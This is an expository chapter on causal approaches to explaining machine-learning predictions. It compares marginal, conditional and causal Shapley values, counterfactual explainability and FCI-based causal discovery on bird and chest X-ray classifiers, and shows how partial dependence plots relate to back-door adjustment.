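Dependence plots show how a model's prediction changes as a feature varies. People who receive a prediction often ask instead how much each feature contributed to it. SHAP and many other attribution methods measure these contributions with Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

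If we learn the features of a case one at a time, our best estimate of the prediction starts at the average over all cases and ends at the prediction itself. A feature's contribution is the change in the estimate when we learn that feature. This change can depend on what we already know, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

Let v(S) be the expected prediction when we know only the features in the set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

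φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The values for all the features add up to the prediction minus the average.

Take a patient on the ward who has both the infection and a positive marker. The prediction is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the two features have 0.5 to share. Once we know the marker, the expected prediction is 1, because the model reads nothing else. The only open question is what to expect when we know about the infection but not the marker. Call that number a. The two possible orders give

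infection: ½ · (a − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1)

marker: ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − a).

To find a, an analyst has to fill in the missing marker, and there are three common ways of doing this:

- **Marginal** values draw it from the whole ward, ignoring the infection. Half of the patients have a positive marker, so a = 0.5.
- **Conditional** values draw it from infected patients, of whom 90% have a positive marker, so a = 0.9.
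- **Causal** values draw it from the ward as it would be if somebody gave everyone the infection. If infection causes the marker, 90% would be positive and a = 0.9. If the marker causes infection, or a third factor causes both, infecting everyone would leave half of the markers positive, so a = 0.5.

The results are as follows, with infection's value first and the marker's second:

| Why infection and marker go together | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
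|---|---|---|---|
| Infection causes the marker | 0 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| The marker causes infection | 0 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.5 |
| A third factor causes both | 0 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.5 |

The same 1,000 patient records fit every row. The correlation shows that infected patients usually have a positive marker, but we need the graph to know whether giving someone the infection would make their marker positive. The values in the marginal and conditional columns don't change from row to row because those methods don't use the graph.

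In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) introduced the causal version and found the same pattern for a linear model that ignores one of its two features. They also considered features that affect each other, such as obesity and sleep apnoea, for which the causal values equal the conditional ones.

Like the choice between forcing and observing a feature, this choice matters only when the features are correlated. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) illustrates this with a simulation of three relevant features and one irrelevant one. At a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant feature on its own appeared to have as large an effect as the other three, because knowing its value was almost as informative as knowing theirs.

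### The dispute over which version is right

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal values. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number entered into the program. Setting one number does not change the others, so the remaining inputs keep their usual distribution. On this view, marginal values already describe an intervention, and computing them requires no knowledge of how the real features affect one another.

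One argument against conditional values uses a model that reads one feature and ignores a second. The two features are always equal, and both are 1 in half of cases. When both are 1, conditional values give each feature 0.25. This would mislead an engineer who wants to know which features the model uses, because changing the second feature never changes the model's output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 using conditional expectations, but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues objected to these efforts, arguing that the marginal expectations were the right quantity to use.

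They also tested both versions on linear models, including models trained on smartphone sensor data, and found that marginal values were closer to the correct answers. This is weak evidence, because they defined the correct answer as a feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The test shows how well the software computes marginal values, but not whether those are the right values to compute.

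Heskes and colleagues doubt that marginal Shapley values explain predictions adequately, because these values ignore indirect effects. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the season, the weather and the long-term trend. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and the temperature was about 13°C on both days. Marginal values explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature, even though 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values, which allowed the season to affect the weather, attributed the predictions to both season and temperature and explained the two days differently.

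They support this with a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would normally have happened. The theory gives a reason to expect people to find causal values natural, although Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that user studies still have to confirm this. It doesn't show that the program uses the season column, and the marginal values for the same two days are better for checking how the program uses its inputs.

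Aas and colleagues defended conditional values in 2019, arguing that marginal values can mislead when features are highly correlated because they rely on combinations that rarely occur. Conditional values avoid such combinations, but they assign the infection a value of 0.2 even if infecting a patient would not change the marker. They suit someone who wants to guess the model's output from partial information, such as the nurse who has only the infection chart.

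### Why causal Shapley values are not total effects

Heskes and colleagues describe causal Shapley values as explaining each feature's total effect, but these values differ from total effects as defined here. In the ward model, infection has a total effect of 0.8 on the prediction but a causal Shapley value of only 0.2 for this patient. Two-thirds of the gap arises because the Shapley value compares infection with the average case (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4) instead of with no infection (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). Averaging over the two orders then halves the 0.4, because infection adds nothing once we know the marker.

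One response is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, as Frye and colleagues do in their asymmetric Shapley values. If infection causes the marker, infection gets 0.4 and the marker 0.1. This gives more credit to root causes, but it makes the values very sensitive to the assumed order. For the model that flags patients with exactly one of two symptoms, a flagged patient's symptoms normally have Shapley values of 0.25 each. If we assume that the first symptom comes before the second, the values become 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no influence on the second.

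The averaging can also produce a value with a misleading sign. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor testing for diabetes by measuring blood glucose in a patient who has eaten breakfast. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, breakfast has no effect on diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrate + 40 · diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose two patients both have a glucose level of 130, but one ate 20 units of carbohydrate and the other ate 100. Without diabetes, we would expect levels of 93 and 125. Breakfast accounts for the second patient's result but not for the first's. The probability of diabetes is above 99% for the first patient and below 0.1% for the second.

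A good model will therefore lower its prediction when the carbohydrate figure rises and the glucose figure stays fixed. That negative input effect is real, but a reader could easily conclude from it that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Statisticians call the underlying pattern collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated among cases with the same value of their common effect.

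A model that has learned this relationship perfectly uses only the quantity glucose − 0.4 · carbohydrate. When glucose can respond to breakfast, one more unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4 and leaves that quantity unchanged, so breakfast has no total effect on the prediction. Martin and Haufe nevertheless find that the causal values of Heskes and colleagues are negative for a large breakfast. If we set breakfast first, its contribution is 0, which matches the total effect. If we set glucose first, breakfast can no longer change it, and a large breakfast lowers the prediction. The causal value is the average of these two contributions, so it is negative. An analyst who wants a total effect should therefore calculate it directly, as a Causal Dependence Plot does.

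Martin and Haufe propose a different correction, called cc-Shapley. It measures how informative a feature is about the real outcome when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. If everyone's glucose were set to 130, glucose would no longer help predict diabetes, with or without the breakfast figure, so breakfast gets a value of 0. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values treated a high body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while cc-Shapley treated it as evidence for diabetes.

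A feature can have a nonzero cc-Shapley value without affecting the outcome. In the simulation, diabetes raises glucose and glucose does not affect diabetes, yet glucose keeps a positive value. Another variant, do-Shapley, intervenes on every feature and gives both glucose and breakfast a value of 0. Martin and Haufe consider this a weakness because a high glucose level is clearly relevant to the diagnosis. But 0 is the correct value for both features when someone is deciding what to change to prevent diabetes.

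### Counterfactual explainability

Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. In *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*, Gao and Zhao (2025) instead ask how much of the variation in a model's predictions comes from each feature. They use "two paradoxical examples" to argue that associations cannot answer this question. Their longer account, *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (2024), also begins with two such examples.

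In the first example, two people each toss a coin and record +1 or −1, and the output is the product of the two numbers. Turning over the first coin always changes the output, but someone who sees only that coin and the output will find no association between them, because the output is +1 half of the time whatever the first coin shows.

The second concerns two identical videos on a website, one of which is an unauthorised copy. We would give the original all of the credit for an outcome because we know the other was copied from it. The data would be the same whichever came first, so someone who had only the data might think it fair to split the credit equally. Gao and Zhao make the same point about a television presenter who reads out a weather model's forecast, and who is therefore exactly as accurate as the model despite doing none of the forecasting.

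Their measure comes from studies of heritability. Imagine that every person had a twin with the same environment but newly drawn genes. The more the twins differ in height, on average, the more of the variation in height is due to genes. If Y is the original output and Y′ is the output after redrawing a feature, the feature's counterfactual explainability is

ξ = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 · Var(Y)).

It is 0 if redrawing the feature never changes the output, and 1 if the old and new outputs are uncorrelated.

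When features affect one another, Gao and Zhao redraw only the part of a feature that its causes do not determine, then recalculate everything that feature influences. The first coin gets a score of 1, while the copied video gets 0 because the original determines it completely, leaving nothing to redraw.

On the ward, the infection has no causes in the graph, so we redraw the infection itself. This changes infection status, and therefore the prediction, for half the patients. The variance of Y − Y′ is 0.5 and that of Y is 0.25, which gives infection a score of 1. For the marker, we redraw only whether it is flipped. This changes 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 18% of predictions, for a score of 0.36. The scores add up to more than 1 because both include the variation that depends on the two features together. If the marker causes infection instead, the marker's score is 1 and the infection's is 0.

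The graph can matter even if the features show no association. Suppose the output is still the product of two numbers, but the second number is the first multiplied by the result of a new coin toss. The two numbers are still statistically independent, but changing the sign of the first now also changes the sign of the second. Their product therefore stays the same, and the first number's score falls from 1 to 0.

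A score like this also depends on facts about individuals that experiments cannot fully reveal. In the ward model, the patients whose markers are flipped would have the wrong marker with or without the infection. Suppose instead that 10% of patients always test positive, 10% always test negative, and the rest have a marker that matches their infection status. Every percentage on the ward stays the same, including those after an intervention. But redrawing the infection now changes the prediction for only 40% of patients, and the infection's score is 0.8 instead of 1.

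Nobody can observe the same patient with and without the infection at once, so the data are not enough to determine which score is right. Under Gao and Zhao's extra assumption that no patient's markers respond in reverse, the score here would be 0.8. The total effect doesn't require this assumption, because it compares averages and is 0.8 under both descriptions.

### Estimating input effects from a log

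Some researchers estimate input effects from recorded inputs and predictions, much as medical researchers estimate a drug's effect from patient records. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) does this for each input in turn. It weights the recorded cases so that the input is no longer associated with the other inputs, then measures how the prediction varies with that input. The paper compares six ways of choosing the weights.

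One test used a neural network trained on 12 features, of which only the first three were related to the correct label. All six methods found significant effects for those three. Khademi and Honavar report that no other feature had an effect, but in their results the twelfth feature also passes the 5% significance threshold under four of the six methods (p = 0.04). This may well be chance, because with nine irrelevant features and independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The network may instead have learned to use the twelfth feature slightly. Changing that input and rerunning the network would have shown whether it had.

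The sizes of the effects were even less certain. Estimates of the first feature's effect ranged from 0.62 to 2.53. The first three features were either all close to 1 or all close to −1, so the data contained almost no cases in which one differed from the other two. The methods had to extrapolate to such cases and did so differently.

In a second test, on a network that predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 voice measurements, some estimated effects were positive under one method and negative under another. Estimates for one measure of voice irregularity ranged from about −4,800 to +23,800, and both extremes were statistically significant. Khademi and Honavar sensibly advise trusting an estimate only where the methods' results largely agree.

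Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, take a different approach, which first looks for the inputs that directly affect the prediction. They define an explanatory causal effect as the change in the prediction when one yes-or-no input changes and all the others stay fixed, which is the input effect. Nothing in the log is an effect of the prediction, so any feature that remains associated with the prediction, whatever other features we hold constant, must be one of its direct causes. If Xᵢ is a direct cause and p stands for the values of the other direct causes, its effect is

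P(prediction = 1 | Xᵢ = 1, p) − P(prediction = 1 | Xᵢ = 0, p).

Any other feature has an effect of 0. On the ward, infection has no association with the prediction among patients with the same marker, so the method correctly drops it. The marker's effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The analyst does not need to know whether infection causes the marker or the reverse.

The method assumes that the log includes every common cause of the recorded variables. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Faithfulness fails if infection and marker always match, because the prediction is then independent of each one given the other, and the data cannot show which one the model uses.

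It fails again for the model that flags cases with exactly one of two symptoms, since neither symptom alone is associated with the prediction. Li and colleagues partly address this by also testing combinations of features. Their results overlapped considerably with those of other explanation methods. In a census dataset, for example, four of their five most important single features were also among the most important under a method that shuffles each column. This overlap is modest support, because several methods can be wrong in the same way. The researchers could have checked the effects by editing inputs and rerunning the forest.

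### When estimation is necessary

Khademi and Honavar assume that the analyst can probe the model and observe its response to any input. With that access, the analyst doesn't need to estimate input effects by weighting recorded cases, since two runs of the model give the effect for one case without statistical error. Averaging over many cases requires more runs but no assumptions about confounders.

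An outside auditor may have only a log, because the owner refuses access or has replaced the model. The auditor can then only estimate effects, which works best if the log contains every input. If f always gives the same output for the same inputs, comparing two recorded cases that differ in only one input gives an input effect exactly. Such pairs are rare, so the auditor needs the statistical methods. An input missing from the log can act as a hidden confounder.

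Total effects on the prediction, by contrast, cannot be worked out from the model alone, even with complete access to it. Running the ward model any number of times would not reveal that infection makes the marker positive. The analyst has to get the rates of positive markers with and without the infection from patient records or an experiment. If the rates come from records, the analyst also needs a graph in which infection causes the marker and nothing confounds the two.

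## Learning a causal graph that includes the prediction

An analyst needs a causal graph of the features to calculate a total effect on the prediction. Medical knowledge may provide one for a hospital ward, but nobody knows in advance how a bird's wing shape, its colouring and the lighting together affect a neural network's classification of a photograph. Sani and colleagues, who published the final version of their method in 2025, propose learning the graph from a table of features and predictions.

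Each row of the table represents an image. Most columns hold macro-level features that people have labelled, such as "curved beak" or "fluid around the lung", and one column holds the model's prediction. The table does not include the pixels. The analyst does not have to run the model, so an outside auditor could use the method with only a log of labelled images and predictions.

Named features are useful because changing one background pixel rarely affects a classifier's output, while photographing the same bird against another background may change the label it assigns. Sani and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, which highlighted the parts of an image that contributed to its classification. A highlighted wing could mean that the network used the wing's shape or its pattern, since both occupy the same pixels.

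### Why confounding returns

As with any learned model, an image classifier's inputs fully determine its output, so no confounder stands between the pixels and the prediction.

A table of named features, by contrast, never describes everything in the picture. Suppose photographers usually catch gulls in bright light over the sea, and a network recognises gulls by the brightness of the image. Gulls also have long wings, so long wings will be associated with the prediction "gull" even though the network ignores them. If the table has a column for brightness, an analyst can compare equally bright images and find that the association disappears. Without that column, species is a hidden confounder, because it affects both wing length and, through the missing brightness feature, the prediction.

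Sani and colleagues assume that the true label (a species or a disease) affects the macro-level features, which affect the pixels, which in turn affect the prediction. Features can also affect one another, as when one lung problem leads to another. An analyst who chooses which features to label can seldom be sure they have included all the relevant ones.

### A Shapley value of zero for a feature that matters

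Leaving out a confounder can mislead even a method that takes account of the causal graph. In an example from Sani and colleagues, a model's prediction depends on three features:

prediction = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂.

Z₃ also influences Z₁, which makes it a confounder of Z₁ and the prediction. They calculate the Shapley value of Z₁ for a case in which Z₁ has its average value. If the table includes Z₃, the value is

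½ · μ₀ · (E[Z₁] · E[Z₃] − E[Z₁Z₃]),

where E stands for an average over all cases. This is usually not zero, because Z₁ and Z₃ vary together. If the table omits Z₃, the formula becomes

(z₁ − E[Z₁]) · (μ₀z₃ + μ₁),

which is zero because z₁ equals its average.

For example, suppose the prediction is Z₁ times Z₃, both features average 0, and their product averages 0.5. For a case with z₁ = 0, the prediction is 0, which is 0.5 below average. The correct Shapley values divide this difference equally, giving −0.25 to each feature. Without Z₃, the value for Z₁ is 0, and a reader might conclude that Z₁ is irrelevant.

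The zero appears only when Z₁ is exactly average or the other bracket is zero. If both features equal 1, the correct value for Z₁ is 0.25, but leaving out Z₃ gives 1. Omitting a confounder therefore usually produces a wrong number that looks plausible.

### How FCI builds a graph

Learning a causal graph from data is called causal discovery. Sani and colleagues use an established algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), which allows for common causes that nobody recorded. They first tested it on simulated images for which they knew the true causal graph.

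Each black-and-white image could contain a circle, a triangle, a vertical bar and a horizontal bar. A yes-or-no label, true for 40% of images, made both bars more likely. Vertical bars made horizontal bars more likely, and both horizontal bars and circles made triangles more likely. Nothing in the simulation influenced whether a circle appeared.

To predict the label, the classifier used a neural network to detect the four shapes and a formula to compute a score from them. The formula added 1.56 for a horizontal bar, 1.28 for a vertical bar and less than 0.1 each for a circle and a triangle, then subtracted 1.83. The classifier predicted 1 if the score was positive, which required both bars, so adding or erasing a triangle never changed the prediction. The classifier was right for 77.89% of 20,000 images.

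Triangles are still strongly associated with the prediction. The simulation's probabilities imply that the classifier predicts 1 for about 62% of images with a triangle and 22% of images without one.

Sani and colleagues then left the horizontal bar out of the table and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the prediction. It works as follows:

1. **Connect everything.** FCI starts with an edge between every pair of columns. Four columns give six edges.
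2. **Test and remove.** FCI tests whether each pair is independent, first across all images and then among images that match on one or more other columns. It deletes the edge if any test finds independence. The circle is independent of the vertical bar and of the prediction, so those two edges go.
3. **Find colliders.** The circle and the prediction each still have an edge to the triangle but none to each other. If the triangle caused the prediction, the circle's influence on the triangle would carry through to the prediction, and the two would be associated. They are not, so the triangle does not cause the prediction. FCI records this with an arrowhead pointing at the triangle.
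4. **Orient the rest.** Further rules settle some of the remaining edge ends. Sani and colleagues also tell FCI that the prediction cannot cause anything in the image, so every edge between a feature and the prediction gets an arrowhead at the prediction.

The edge between the triangle and the prediction now has an arrowhead at both ends, which means that neither causes the other, so they must share a hidden cause. That cause is the missing horizontal bar. FCI also correctly identifies the vertical bar as a possible cause of the prediction.

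Step 2 is more complicated with larger tables. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that FCI must also try some sets of columns that are not direct neighbours of the pair, because hidden common causes can make the neighbours insufficient.

The circle has no influence on the prediction, but the result depends on including it in the table. Without it, the triangle, the vertical bar and the prediction would all remain connected to each other, and FCI would find no collider. It would then also identify the triangle as a possible cause. A table can therefore contain every feature an expert considers relevant and still lack the one needed to rule out a false cause.

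### What each edge allows an analyst to conclude

Three kinds of edge can connect a feature to the prediction:

| Edge | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature causes the prediction, directly or through other features. |
| Feature ↔ prediction | The feature does not cause the prediction. The two share a hidden common cause. |
| Feature o→ prediction | The feature may cause the prediction, the two may share a hidden common cause, or both. |

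A plain arrow means that the feature has some effect on the prediction when other variables can respond to it, but it doesn't show the size or sign of that effect. It also doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. As Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *FoundCause*, a correct FCI graph uses a plain arrow when one variable causes the other and a hidden variable affects both.

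The circle in the third type means that FCI could not determine the mark at that end of the edge. Because the analyst has already put an arrowhead at the prediction, this edge remains when a feature is still associated with the prediction after every test and no rule determines the mark at the feature's end. It is therefore weak evidence of causation.

If there is no edge between a feature and the prediction, some set of other recorded features accounts for any association between the two, though the feature may still affect the prediction through those other features. In some datasets, every remaining edge may be undecided. Sani and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of the analysis, since it correctly shows that the features and assumptions are not enough to identify causes.

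### The two assumptions behind the graph

FCI converts facts about association into facts about causes, and it needs an assumption for each direction.

Under the *Markov* assumption, if a graph includes all common causes, then once we know a variable's direct causes, no other variables give further information about it, except those it affects. In the simulation, once we know whether an image has a circle and a horizontal bar, knowing whether it has a vertical bar gives no further information about whether it has a triangle. If two variables remain associated whatever else we take into account, the assumption implies a causal connection or a hidden common cause, unless the way people selected the data created the association.

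FCI assumes *faithfulness*, which means that no independence comes only from a coincidence in the strengths of the causes. Suppose fluid around the lung raises a model's pneumonia score but also hides a cloudy patch that would have raised it by the same amount. The two influences cancel out, so the score is independent of the fluid. FCI would then delete the edge between the fluid and the score, although both influences are real.

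Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) point out in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* that near-cancellations can be common, and a limited sample may not distinguish a very weak association from none. If both assumptions hold, FCI approaches the right answer as the data grows. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) caution in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that this kind of guarantee generally gives no error probability for a sample of a given size.

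### Bird photographs and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues applied the method to two neural networks trained on real images:

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538 | 240 |
| Prediction | One of nine groups, such as gulls or sparrows | Pneumonia or not |
| Features | 26 | 7 |
| Accuracy on test images | 86.57% of 529 | 74.55% of 55 |
| Resamples | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis, infiltration, effusion |

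The bird images came from a public collection in which each photograph has 312 yes-or-no labels. Sani and colleagues combined these into 26 features with several categories each. For the X-rays, they used seven findings that a program had extracted from radiologists' written reports, including atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), infiltration (a cloudy area), and effusion (fluid around the lung).

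For each resample, they drew images at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and ran FCI again. They then counted how often each feature had either a plain arrow or an undecided edge into the prediction, so a feature could score highly without FCI ever establishing that it was a cause. In the X-ray graphs, the edges from the three leading findings were sometimes plain arrows and sometimes undecided.

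The results seem reasonable, since wing and tail shape help people tell birds apart and the three lung findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But nobody knows which features either network uses, so there is no ground truth to check the results against. A radiologist could have named the same three findings without seeing the network, so their plausibility mainly reflects what is known about pneumonia.

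The choice of X-rays creates a more specific problem. The 120 pneumonia images could contain any of the seven findings, but Sani and colleagues picked the 120 comparison images from those whose reports had "no findings", so all seven features are 0 for every comparison image. Even a lung nodule unrelated to pneumonia would appear only in the pneumonia images, and a network could do well by separating abnormal lungs from normal ones.

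This is a form of selection bias, which occurs when variables in the analysis influence which cases enter the dataset. FCI can represent this bias with additional edge types, but Sani and colleagues leave these out because they consider them irrelevant to their purposes.

It also leaves little data for the tests. To check whether one finding is related to the prediction given the other six, FCI has to compare images that match on all six, and six yes-or-no findings form 64 groups. All the comparison images fall into the group with no findings, so the other 63 groups contain at most 120 images in total. Every image in those 63 groups shows pneumonia, so the prediction varies within them only when the network makes a mistake.

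The bird dataset is larger, but its features have more categories. Matching images on four features with five categories each creates 625 groups, which average fewer than six images.

### Labels and possible changes

FCI can use only the labels it is given. Sani and colleagues conclude that the bird network uses wing shape and wing pattern but not wing colour. However, they grouped blue, yellow and red wings into one category, and grey, black, brown and reddish-brown wings into another. This table would not show whether the network distinguished yellow wings from red ones.

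Errors in the labels can also create false causes. Suppose half of the patients have a disease that produces both effusion and infiltration. Each finding is present in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, independently of the other. The model predicts 1 if there is effusion and ignores infiltration. With perfect labels, infiltration is independent of the prediction given effusion, so FCI correctly removes the edge between infiltration and the prediction.

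Now suppose the effusion label is wrong for 10% of images, chosen at random. Among images labelled as having effusion, the model predicts 1 for 98% of those with infiltration and 66% of those without. Infiltration keeps its edge to the prediction, and FCI may mark it as a possible cause. More images would only strengthen the evidence for the association. Labels extracted from written reports could easily contain errors like this, because a report can omit something visible in the image.

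Labelling by hand takes time, but Sani and colleagues found no automatic method that suited their purpose. Some produced edited images or abstract quantities that people could not name, and another needed labelled categories to begin with.

It is also unclear what it would mean to change some of these features. The bird labels divide wing shape into rounded, pointed, broad, tapered and long. An artist could make a wing longer by stretching it, which would also stretch its pattern, or by adding feathers at the tip. The network might respond differently to each edit, just as diet and surgery may affect the heart differently even though both reduce weight.

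A similar choice arises for lung fluid. Draining the fluid may allow a collapsed part of the lung to expand, so a new X-ray could show less atelectasis as well. Editing the fluid out of the old X-ray would leave the atelectasis unchanged. FCI's arrows correspond to draining the fluid, since they include effects that pass through other features. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that some labelled features may not correspond to anything people can change.

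### How reliable causal discovery is

Ramsey and colleagues, including one of FCI's inventors, call the algorithm's strategy "fragile in practice". FCI deletes an edge as soon as one test finds independence, so every additional test is a chance to delete an edge by mistake. The bird table has 27 columns, including the prediction. Sani and colleagues limited FCI to matching on at most four columns at a time, but this still allows up to 15,276 tests for each pair.

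One mistake can lead to others. In the shapes simulation, if the sample had been too small to detect the association between the circle and the triangle, FCI would have deleted the edge between them. It would then have found no collider at the triangle and would have reported the triangle as a possible cause of the prediction. Contradictory test results can also produce a graph that no causal structure could generate.

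Ramsey and colleagues designed an algorithm that runs fewer, more carefully chosen tests than FCI. Of the methods they proposed, it best balanced precision and reliability. They also tried a deliberately crude method that never reports a hidden common cause, and it often matched the first algorithm's accuracy. General accuracy scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a method can find hidden common causes, and finding them is the reason for using FCI here.

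Blöbaum and colleagues tested that ability by hiding variables and checking whether FCI's double-headed edges identified the pairs with a hidden common cause. They measured success by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. When they left out pairs in which one variable causes the other, FCI scored 0.209 on simulated data and 0.228 on five networks with well-connected variables hidden. On 14 benchmark datasets with variables hidden at random, it scored 0.075. FCI may do better at classifying edges into a prediction, because the analyst already knows that the prediction causes none of the features.

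*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of causal discovery methods, and its results are not much more encouraging. Its 18 methods included PC, a simpler relative of FCI that assumes no hidden common causes. On three groups of simulated problems with 1,000 rows each, PC's average F1 scores for finding arrows were 0.31, 0.33 and 0.22, compared with 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 for a control that considered the variables in random order. PC did much better than the control on a count of wrong edges. On real datasets, the best F1 score without experimental data was 0.39. The method that led on all three simulated groups, with scores between 0.52 and 0.63, scored only 0.21 on the real datasets.

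The comparison also found that most of the improvement from extra data came between 100 and 1,000 rows, so a dataset the size of the X-ray one would probably benefit from more images. More images would not fix problems with the labels or with how the images were selected.

Causal discovery methods do not always improve on simple correlation. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, studied 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Experts judged which company actions, such as closing a business, directly affect which items in the accounts. For each action, the researchers used each method to rank the items by how likely a direct effect seemed. Simple correlation between the action and later accounts had an AUROC of 0.824, while the discovery methods, including a variant of FCI, ranged from 0.528 to 0.700. These results may not apply to images,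 which differ greatly from company accounts, and the expert judgements may contain errors.

They found that a simple comparison needed an action to occur about 752 times to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The X-ray dataset has at most 120 images with any given finding. Effects on a classifier may be much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, but FCI's failure to connect lung masses and nodules to the prediction is still weak evidence that the network ignores them.

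As with surrogate trees, a result can be stable across repeated runs and still be wrong. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman describes a neural method by Kalainathan and colleagues that gave different graphs for the same data depending on its random starting values. In 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times, and it included one incorrect edge 95 times. FCI has no random starting values, so the variation that Sani and colleagues measured comes from resampling the images. But if the labels or the choice of images produce a misleading association, most resamples will contain it.

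Causal discovery has had more success at suggesting what to test. Glymour and colleagues describe a study that looked for genes affecting the flowering time of thale cress, a small plant. The researchers had measurements of 21,326 genes from only 47 plant samples. They ran PC on 100 random halves of the data and ranked the genes by how consistently they appeared to matter. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering time. The researchers could test nine of the others with mutant plants, and four of those also affected it. An analyst with access to an image classifier can check a shortlist of features much faster by editing images and rerunning the model.

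## From a pattern in the model to a cause in the world

A hospital that wants fewer patients to deteriorate needs to know how a feature affects the outcome. Explanations of a learned model do not measure this, though researchers sometimes write as if they did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists statements from published applied papers, including "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a statement without strong assumptions about how the data came about. For partial dependence plots, we can state those assumptions exactly.

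### A formula with two uses

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the partial dependence formula matches back-door adjustment, which Pearl introduced in 1993. This is the same adjustment that removed infection's influence when we calculated the marker's effect on deterioration. If x is the value of the chosen feature, c stands for the values of all the other features, and Y is the outcome, the two formulas are

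PD(x) = Σ_c p(c) · f(x, c)

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_c p(c) · E[Y | x, c].

E[Y | x, c] is the average outcome among cases with features x and c. A model that estimates risks well outputs approximately this average, so the two formulas give nearly the same result. The plot then shows the feature's effect on the outcome if back-door adjustment is valid for these features.

The original ward model outputs 1 or 0 according to the marker rather than estimating risks, so its plots are not reliable evidence about deterioration. A model trained properly on both columns would output 0.8 for infected patients and 0.2 for the others, whatever their marker. Its plot for infection would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and its plot for the marker would be flat at 0.5, matching the true effects of 0.6 and 0.

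Back-door adjustment is valid if the other features meet Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- None of them is an effect of the chosen feature, whether direct or indirect.
- Together they block every back-door path. This is a path between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the feature.

The only back-door path for the marker is marker ← infection → deterioration. Comparing patients with the same infection status blocks it.

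### Missing confounders and fixed consequences

Suppose the table has no infection column. A model trained on the marker alone outputs 0.74 for a positive marker and 0.26 for a negative one, so its plot rises by 0.48. The model is as accurate as the marker allows, and the plot describes it correctly. But changing the marker would still not help the patients. The rise comes from the back-door path through infection, which no column in the table blocks.

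Including the infection column causes a different error if the marker is a toxin that makes infection more likely. The patient records are the same as before, so training gives the same model, and the plot for the marker is flat. But removing the toxin would prevent infections. The plot doesn't show this benefit because it holds each patient's infection status fixed.

| | Marker is a by-product | Marker is a toxin |
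|---|---|---|
| True effect of the marker on deterioration | 0 | 0.48 |
| Rise in the plot for a model with both columns | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in the plot for a model with the marker only | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The analyst cannot use predictive accuracy to decide which model to use. The model with both columns predicts better in either case, but its plot is wrong if the marker is a toxin.

Extra columns can also cause collider bias, as the glucose reading did for breakfast and diabetes. Holding a feature fixed normally blocks a path that runs through it, but opens the path if the feature is a collider on it. Zhao and Hastie give an example in which one feature, D, is a confounder on the path A ← D → Y and a collider on the path A ← C → D ← E → Y. Holding only D fixed blocks the first path but opens the second, so the analyst has to hold C or E fixed as well.

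The remedy is to choose the features from a causal graph before averaging. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* calls these features an adjustment set and describes how to use them to predict the effect of an intervention when the graph is known.

Flaxman and colleagues try to estimate causal effects without a graph for the particular dataset. They generate many simulated tables from causal models whose effects they know, and train a neural network to estimate those effects from the tables. On new simulated tables, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects when the causal models were linear, but only 0.74 when they included hidden confounders. Using simple correlations between features and outcomes as the estimates gave 0.62 and 0.60, respectively.

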